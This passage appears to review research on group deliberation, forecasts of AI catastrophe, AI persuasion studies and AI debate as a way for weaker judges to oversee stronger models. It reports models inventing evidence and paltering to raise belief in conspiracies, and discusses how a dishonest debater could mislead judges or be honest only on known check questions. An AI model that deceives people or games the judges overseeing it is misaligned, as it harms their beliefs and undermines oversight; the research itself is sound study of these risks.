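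Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires numerical questions with known answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then formed groups of five, which discussed some of the questions and agreed on estimates. The average of the groups' estimates was much more accurate than the average of the original individual ones. Averaging the estimates of as few as four groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than averaging the entire crowd's individual estimates.

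These groups could not prove how tall the Eiffel Tower is, but they could discuss how many storeys it might have and reject absurd guesses. Averaging the answers of several groups then cancelled some of the remaining errors. Discussion within groups helped the researchers because the groups stayed separate from one another.

In Burdea and Woon's experiment with true and false statements, groups of five that chatted before voting did worse on easy statements, even though chat raised the accuracy of individual votes on those statements from 77% to 81%. Without chat, majority voting cancelled many individual errors. With chat, 65% to 70% of group votes were unanimous, up from 15% to 20%, which left fewer groups in which a majority could outvote members who were wrong.

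Chat still raised the groups' accuracy across all the statements from 53% to 60%, but its effect varied greatly from one statement to another. Every group that chatted rejected the false claim that Rome hosted the 1896 Olympics, and every one also rejected a senator's true claim that 90% of Americans wanted stronger background checks on gun sales. Anyone who remembers that Athens hosted the 1896 games can say so, and others may recognise the answer, whereas a polling figure is easier to doubt than to confirm.

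Some groups barely argued. In one, the whole discussion of the false claim that the number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States had risen since 2007 consisted of four people writing that they thought it was true. Harder statements prompted longer discussions and more reasoning, which may be why chat helped with those.

Iaryczower, Shi and Shum (2016) found a similar pattern in American appeals courts. They estimated how often panels of judges would have made mistakes if they had voted without deliberating. The data allow a range of estimates, but deliberation can reduce mistakes when the judges tend to disagree beforehand or have imprecise information. Otherwise it tends to make the court less effective.

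Questions that make people confident and wrong remain a problem. In *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants answered multiple-choice questions, saw an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and revised their own. The group's final accuracy depended heavily on how often a question attracted confident wrong answers. People influenced one another even on purely logical questions, which they could in principle have worked out themselves.

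### Months of argument about human extinction

Most of these discussions lasted minutes or hours, so the participants might have converged with more time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Philip Tetlock, ran a much longer test from June to October 2022, a tournament in which 169 people forecast the risks of human extinction and other catastrophes. They included 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, and 80 others, mostly experts on particular risks. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, and then read other teams' reasoning. The organisers rewarded good explanations as well as good forecasts.

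Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) report that superforecasters and experts remained far apart. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

One possible explanation was that the two sides had not engaged closely enough. In 2023 the institute therefore recruited 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks they read each other's arguments, talked, and tried to identify events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds.

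| Group | Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) concluded that neither side had moved much towards the other. One of the most useful questions they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would report, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow a gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

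The two sides agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%, so much of their disagreement was about timing. They also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Many sceptics wanted strong evidence before they would believe in an unprecedented catastrophe, while many of the concerned participants thought that building systems more capable than people was dangerous unless someone showed otherwise.

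These participants had time and a shared interest in being right, and many had a record of careful thinking. But their argument did not rest on a small claim that one side could check in front of the other. A judge would have had to choose between two views of how much evidence a claim about an unprecedented event requires, and no rule of debate settles that choice.

By 2025 the institute could score the tournament's short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and the experts 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened,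 and the experts 24.6%.

So the more worried group had been closer to the truth on AI progress, and months of argument had not persuaded the other group. But across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. People who predicted recent events better did not give consistently higher or lower chances of extinction, so we can't tell from these scores which side is right about 2100.

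## Whether true claims persuade better when one side speaks

The forecasters who disagreed about AI could answer one another, but most persuasion experiments have only one speaker. That person or AI model argues for a position, and the researchers measure how much the listener's view shifts towards it. Consultancy also has one speaker and no opponent.

These experiments can show how much truth helps a speaker whom nobody contradicts. Suppose a seller says that a house has a new roof. If buyers believe him more often when the roof really is new, they must be getting clues from his evidence, his manner or their own knowledge of houses. If they believe him equally often either way, truth gives him no advantage when he speaks alone. It could still help him in a debate, where he could expose a rival who lied about the roof. A true claim may also do well unopposed and then lose to an opponent who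 raises spurious objections.

To measure truth's advantage, researchers must have the same speaker argue for both true and false claims. A speaker can be very persuasive and still do better when arguing for the truth. For example, one who moves listeners 30 points towards true claims and 10 towards false ones has a 20-point truth advantage. A poor persuader who moves listeners 2 points either way has no truth advantage.

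### Arguing against conspiracy theories, and for them

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo talk with Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. Each participant first wrote down the theory and the evidence for it, and the model replied to that evidence over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, but hardly changed in a control group that discussed something else with the model. In the experiment with a follow-up, the effect was still there two months later.

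The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper after the researchers found inconsistencies in their data (Retraction Watch, *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 2,044 believers, and the reduction was still about 20%.

This is good evidence that people will give up a false belief when someone answers their reasons for it. But the model argued only against conspiracy theories, so the study can't show whether it would have been less persuasive arguing for them.

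Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. In all but one experiment, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so a model arguing against a theory was nearly always on the true side. The table shows how far belief, measured from 0 to 100, moved in the assigned direction.

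| Model | Arguing for the conspiracy | Arguing against it | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | +6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | +9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

When GPT-4o was free to lie, it was about as persuasive arguing for falsehood as for truth. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.0 points in favour of falsehood to 1.0 in favour of truth in the first experiment, and from 1.7 in favour of falsehood to 3.6 in favour of truth in the second. Results for the newer models go in both directions, with no consistent advantage for truth. In the first two experiments, listeners also rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them.

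Correct arguments did far better than wrong ones on the Linda problem, where readers can check every step in their heads. But someone in the middle of a chat can't check an invented government report. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, one participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%.

Participants chose theories they already half believed, which probably also made the advantage smaller, because the model was defending falsehoods they found plausible. False claims chosen at random might be much less persuasive. But plausible falsehoods are the right test for AI debate, because a debater that can choose its lie will choose a plausible one.

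Truth did better on two other measures. With the first version of GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard the case against a conspiracy moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points with any model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. If so, a judge who has to defend a verdict publicly might be harder to fool, but these experiments didn't test that.

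### A quiz with paid persuaders

Conspiracy theories are an unusual kind of falsehood. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions with two possible answers. Of the 888 quiz takers in their first experiment, 180 worked alone. The rest chatted with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Persuaders had instructions to argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. A second experiment used the model DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

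| Persuader | Score of people working alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

The last column gives the expected score of someone whose adviser argues for the right answer half the time. With a human adviser, quiz takers would score the same as they did alone, because honest people helped them as much as dishonest ones hurt them. With either model, they would score slightly worse than alone. In percentage points, the truth advantage was therefore zero for human persuaders and negative for the models.

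However, this measure is biased against truth because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people who already get 70% right have more room to get worse than to get better. Claude corrected a net 41% of the wrong answers (29.8% of the total) and spoiled a net 22% of the right ones (70.2%). Measured this way, truth did about twice as well. But some of that difference must come from what people knew beforehand, because someone who knows an answer is harder to sway than someone who guessed.

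Comparing odds gives a third result. The odds of being right were about 2.4 to 1 for people working alone. Claude doubled those odds, to 4.7 to 1, when it argued for the right answer and roughly halved them, to 1.2 to 1, when it argued for the wrong one. These effects are nearly equal in size, which suggests that truth has almost no advantage. The quiz therefore doesn't settle whether truth has a moderate edge or none. A lone adviser isn't safe either way, because people who heard Claude argue for a wrong answer were wrong 45% of the time.

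With each further question, quiz takers became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude's wrong advice, while their likelihood of following its right advice showed no clear decline. After someone stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. An overseer could use this by mixing in questions whose answers the judge knows, though a capable debater might recognise them and be honest only on those.

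### More claims, true or not

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes a model persuasive. In it, 19 models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and the researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The study can compare true and false statements made in support of a position, but not true and false positions, because most of the issues have no known right answer.

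The models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with facts, or what looked like facts. Telling a model to focus on information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The same instruction also made some models less accurate. Under it, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

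Optimising for persuasion had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. This method resembles training a debater on a judge's verdicts, except that there was no opponent to object.

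In these results, inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making more claims, rather than the reason that making more claims persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This test is weak evidence, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, too, inaccurate claims did not increase persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Even so, training would not discourage lies if it rewarded them as much as facts.

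A later study supports the same conclusion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but the models still shifted listeners' views 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models' replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

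Listeners in these conversations could hardly tell when a persuader was being inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. These results are the most direct evidence here against the recognition claim, at least for statements a listener has no time to look up.

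AI debates normally limit how much each side can say, which would remove the advantage of sheer volume. But if refuting a claim takes longer than making it, as Brandolini's remark implies, a strict limit could also leave the honest debater without enough room to reply.

Other results from 2026 measure only the strength of persuasion. In the same comparison of models and people, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a charity. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Support shifted by about 1 percentage point after eight weeks, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. One reason for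 the difference is that 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never saw it mention the subject.

The chatbot argued for a basic income with people who opposed it and against one with people who supported it. Nobody knows which group it was leading towards the truth, so neither the 1-point nor the 21-point result is evidence about whether truth has an advantage. The results are still relevant to a judge whose job is to read a whole argument, because that situation is much closer to the open conversation than to the covert one.

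### Speakers who may use only accurate statements

In the third conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments. This gave truth a clear advantage. Arguments against conspiracies remained about as effective as before, with an effect of 11.0 points, while the effect of arguments for them fell from 11.9 points to 4.6.

About half of that advantage came from the model changing sides. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory, it didn't try to, and often argued against the theory as it presented the facts. Those conversations lowered belief in the theory by 14 points. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the model would have followed either instruction, the advantage shrank from 6.4 points to 3.1 (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 6.1). The smaller figure is the better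 guide to AI debate, because a debater rewarded for winning has no reason to abandon its side.

The results for GPT-5.2 show how much a speaker's willingness to mislead matters. Even when allowed to invent evidence, it tried to promote the conspiracy in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in the conspiracy fell by 14 points on average. That is reassuring about GPT-5.2 as an adviser, but the listeners were no better at resisting falsehood, since they just heard less of it.

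The model could still mislead people under the accuracy rule. Only 6% of the restricted model's claims for conspiracies were clearly false, yet it still raised belief in those conspiracies. It could pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them, which psychologists call paltering. For example, a speaker might correctly say that a company's director sold shares a week before a factory fire, without adding that he sold the same number every month. A fact-checker would pass the statement, so a rule against false statements can't replace an opponent who knows about the other sales.

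### What an opponent could add

In the same experiments, everyone who had heard a model promote a conspiracy then talked, for ethical reasons, with a second model that rebutted the first one's false claims, much as an opponent would. This lowered belief by 19.2 points in the first experiment, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, leaving it 3.2 points below.

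The lie may still have affected people's beliefs after it was corrected. In the two experiments, people who heard only the case against a conspiracy ended with belief 12.1 and 12.9 points below their starting level, a larger drop than among those who heard the lie and then the correction. The comparison is rough, because the model giving the correction had instructions to rebut particular false claims rather than make the whole case against the theory.

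In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a conspiracy also received a correction, but they kept their new doubts. So a second speaker reversed persuasion only when the first had argued for something false. AI debate needs this pattern, which appeared even though true claims had not been consistently more persuasive when people heard only the first speaker.

The corrections had several advantages that an honest debater would lack. People who had heard a model promote a conspiracy first read a warning that it might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood. The correcting model could see the first model's instructions, so it knew which side had been told to mislead. The first model could not reply to the correction. In a debate, both sides accuse each other of lying, and the judge gets no official warning about either.

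The experiments also left out the hardest test for truth, in which an honest speaker is followed by a dishonest one who "corrects" true claims with invented evidence. The second model always had instructions to correct falsehoods. If dishonest corrections worked as well as the honest ones did, the result would depend on who spoke last.

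## Experiments in which AI systems debate before a weaker judge

An honest debater lacks the advantages that the correcting models had in the conspiracy experiments. Since 2018, researchers have tested how well honest debaters do without those advantages by having two AI systems, or people standing in for them, argue before a judge who knows less than they do. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the debaters to be persuasive but did not train them to win, so the dishonest debaters had fairly little practice at deceiving judges.

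### Accuracy, gain and win rate

Researchers report three numbers that are easy to confuse. Judge accuracy is the share of questions the judge gets right after the debate. The gain is that accuracy minus the accuracy under another arrangement, such as consultancy or the judge answering alone. The honest side's win rate is the share of debates that the honest debater wins.

If researchers assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, and the judge must pick one of these answers, the judge's accuracy equals the win rate of the debater defending the right answer. The two measures can differ when both debaters may defend the same answer, or when the judge may choose an answer that neither defended.

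Neither number measures what the debate contributed. If a judge already knows 90% of the answers, the honest side will win about 90% of the time even if the arguments are useless. The judge's gain in accuracy over answering alone is a better measure. But many published gains use consultancy as the baseline, and a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time can make a judge less accurate than she would be alone.

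### Debates over handwritten digits

In the 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. One claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing six pixels of the digit, one at a time, to the judge, an image classifier trained to recognise digits from six random pixels. The programs chose their pixels by searching through thousands of possible continuations, with full access to the judge, so they played nearly as well as possible.

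The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from random pixels. In debates, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, where a win required beating all nine possible lies in separate games. That requirement makes the two figures more comparable than they seem, although the first is an accuracy among ten digits and the second is a win rate in two-player contests.

However, the liar had to name its digit at the start. When it could instead win with any wrong digit the judge ended up preferring, the honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%, so about half of the gain came from making the liar commit. Commitment mattered even more with four pixels, where the honest player won 85.2% of the time with it and 59.7% without it. The judge's accuracy from four random pixels was 48.2%.

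The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was a rule that let players reveal only pixels containing ink, so the honest player could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have had a line.

### Stories the judge could not read properly

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 14 writers read stories of about 5,000 words and argued for right or wrong answers to questions about them. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and decide. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations, and adding the arguments did not help.

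One possible reason was that the writers never answered each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. Its 16 judges, picked for their skill, had up to five minutes per decision. They were right 74.8% of the time with quotations only, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign that the arguments helped. Yet when the researchers graded a sample of the arguments, those for right answers scored higher.

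A better argument might not have helped, as one of their questions suggests. The question was what an alien ship in the story was mainly concerned about, and the wrong answer mentioned bounty hunters. The honest writer correctly objected that the story contains no bounty hunters, which was enough to refute that answer. But no quotation can prove that something is absent from a story, and the judge didn't have time to read it all.

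Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023, with debaters who could read the story and judges who could see only what the debaters quoted. When people debated, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancies. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the baselines were different. Parrish's team tested whether arguments help judges more than the evidence alone, while Michael's team tested whether judges do better hearing two opposing debaters than a single consultant.

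When AI models argued in place of people, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. The models quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what they quoted in debates was repetition. They were also much worse than people at arguing for a wrong answer, which made consultancy look safer than it would be with a capable liar.

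Stronger models did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Their debates helped weaker AI judges, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Accuracy also rose when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, so the extra skill helped the honest side more than the dishonest one. This fits the central claim, at least when the debaters can quote from a text that the judge can't see.

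*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the researchers chose the consultant's side at random. But on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little better than letting the judge answer alone, and sometimes worse.

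The information gap therefore explains a good deal of debate's early success. A judge who can't see the story starts near 50% accuracy, and any genuine quotation gives her evidence that the liar can't forge. Debate helps her by fetching that evidence, but this doesn't show that a judge can follow reasoning beyond her own ability. Overseers may need help with both finding evidence and following reasoning. METR's staff had the Hugging Face transcripts but could not read them all, so an honest debater who found the right passage would have been valuable to them. Someone judging a difficult proof needs help with the reasoning, because she can see every line and still not know whether the proof is right.

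### When a critic knows better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the second kind of problem. It used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, all of which a computer could mark. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, an open form of consultancy, only the proposer spoke.

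No AI system had to argue for something it believed to be false. The adviser in the consultancy was therefore usually trying to be right, which makes this consultancy a tougher baseline than the usual one.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's score for identifying correct solutions and its score for identifying incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of about 41%. The table shows how much macro-F1 changed when a critic took part, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked something out for itself.

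| Debaters and judge | Task | Change with a critic (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
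| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gains in the first three rows are large, considering that Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles alone. They came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the reasoning behind it. The figure for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Extra computation does not seem to explain the gains on code, since adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap.

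In the successful pairs, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. All the models that debated were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so this alone was not enough for a pair to succeed.

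With only five pairs, this is more a plausible hypothesis than a rule. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so it is impossible to tell from these data which one matters. The two judges that had the most difficulty with checking were also in the pairs where both conditions failed. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the critic's advantage from the models' general ability.

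These debates also had no counterpart to the toy model's unscrupulous critic, who attacks true claims. The critics behaved like its scrupulous critic, who stays silent when it finds no real flaw. They mostly erred by approving wrong solutions and seldom invented objections to right ones. In the successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. That is good if the critic is honest, but the experiment shows little about how the same judge would cope with a critic that had a reason to mislead it.

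Elasky and colleagues then removed the rebuttals, leaving the solution and the critic's opening statement. This made no measurable difference, and in the successful pairs judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) also reports that judges were equally accurate after one turn and two. The counter-arguments in the Parrish experiment had not helped either.

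This fits poorly with the theory. In the proofs, the later moves matter most because they narrow a large dispute to one step that the judge can check. These experiments give good support for adding an independent critic, which takes less computation than a debate, but little evidence on whether narrowing works. Narrowing may be unnecessary on problems that the judge can check once someone points to the flaw.

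Some weak judges may do better without a debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step to try to reach a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average but worsened those of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison used only one pair of advisers. The weakest judges' improvement fits the behaviour of the judges who merely summarised their critics, since a judge who can't test either side's claims gains little from seeing them argue.

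### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether claims were true, including one about how well homemade cloth masks block the virus. Each person answered before and after either reading a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o or questioning a single copy that argued for an assigned side. The debaters could cite scientific sources.

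*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Each participant judged one debate, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

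| Human judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues, everyone | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about 7 points from debate, compared with their own earlier answers. The abstract gives improvements of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics, but these figures compare debate with consultancy. The groups differed because consultancy made the mainstream judges worse. When they had the right answer and the consultant argued against it, they kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the sceptics. Among sceptics, the difference between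 debate and consultancy was not statistically significant.

Debate also made people's confidence more accurate than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debates and worse after consultancies.

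In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, 38 of the 92 judges were right before the debate and 53 after it. Nineteen had corrected a wrong answer and four had given up a right one, which is good evidence that the debates pushed people towards the truth more often than away from it. Among the 80 judges in the consultancy condition, the number who were right fell from 41 to 39, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

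The result is much weaker evidence that the participants were good judges. If 92 people chose their answers by tossing a coin, at least 53 would be right about one time in eleven. The final scores after debate and consultancy differed by about 9 points, which could also easily be chance in groups of this size. The debate group happened to start 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Even after the debate, people who had begun with a false general belief were right only 44% of the time.

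The choice of topics may also have helped the honest side. There were only ten, and in each the true statement was that scientists or engineers had succeeded at something and the false one was that they had not. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, the honest debater could name Concorde and the year it entered service, while the dishonest debater had to argue that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." If the truth had been that something did not exist, the dishonest debater could have supplied the impressive details, like the fabricated evidence in the conspiracy experiments. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

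To test whether the benefit of debate extended to other claims, Carro and colleagues asked another group about a different claim on the same topic. After the debate, the group's accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly better than guessing.

AI judges reacted differently from one another. Most started with high scores because the facts were probably in their training data. To get more wrong answers, the researchers also ran the debates with judges whose instructions gave them a belief about the topic, true for half of them and false for the rest.

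| AI judge | Own knowledge, before and after debate | Induced beliefs, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

GPT-5.2 improved significantly when using its own knowledge, as did GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with induced beliefs, so the paper's title is too sweeping. But Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5% when using its own knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 84.4% and fell to 76.6% after consultancy. Its score after debate was 2 points higher than after consultancy but still 6 points below where it started, so comparing debate only with consultancy would miss the decline.

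The results with induced beliefs are hard to interpret. The judge was told to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have found the honest debater unconvincing, or it may have just been following the instruction to take that point of view. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when its assigned belief was true and less accurate when it was false, but a model that was only playing the assigned role might show the same pattern.

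Rahman and colleagues got better results from judges with assigned characters. GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time when it played a person with given beliefs and background, and 69.8% when it didn't. But GPT-4o was also the debater, so the judge was no weaker than the debater. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.7% on the same kind of debate, about the same as the human judges.

### Panels of judges

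Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several judges might be better than one judge. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had judged the same debate separately, and counted each group's majority as its verdict. The groups' verdicts were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges had more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of any arrangement of human judges in that study.

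These figures did not come from new debates, and arithmetic explains part of the improvement. Individuals in the groups gained 13 points, while the groups gained 19. As with the mock juries in close cases, a majority vote magnifies a shift among its members. If three people make mistakes independently and each goes from being right 45% of the time to 60%, their majority goes from being right 43% of the time to 65%, without any further effect from the debate.

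Confident judges were right more often. Of the people who judged a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right. Of the roughly 28% who were at least 85% confident, 75.0% were right. An overseer could use only the confident verdicts and set the others aside for further work, but a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

Discussing the debate with one another did not make human judges more accurate. In groups of two to four, they were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it for three to ten minutes, though their confidence rose by 5 points. When a person instead discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite sides, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

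The AI panels had three or seven judges with induced beliefs. Judges with true beliefs outnumbered those with false beliefs by one, or the reverse. Uniform panels used copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels mixed five models and gave each a different background. The table shows how often judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion.

| Panel | Right minority gives way | Wrong minority gives way |
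|---|---|---|
| Three judges, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven judges, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges who were right gave up their position more often than judges who were wrong, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. Carro and colleagues suggest that this could be evidence against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also offer another explanation, that the judges with false beliefs stuck more firmly to their instructions. In the three-judge uniform panels, the difference was not statistically significant once Carro and colleagues adjusted for the judges' confidence.

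The reversal in diverse panels is stronger evidence, at least for panels of seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of those panels from 58.3% to 64.3% but slightly lowered the accuracy of uniform ones. Copies of one model presumably find the same bad arguments convincing, so a judge who is right gets no help resisting them. However, the diverse panels differed in both their models and their assigned backgrounds, so it is unclear which made the difference. The experiment did not test voting in diverse panels.

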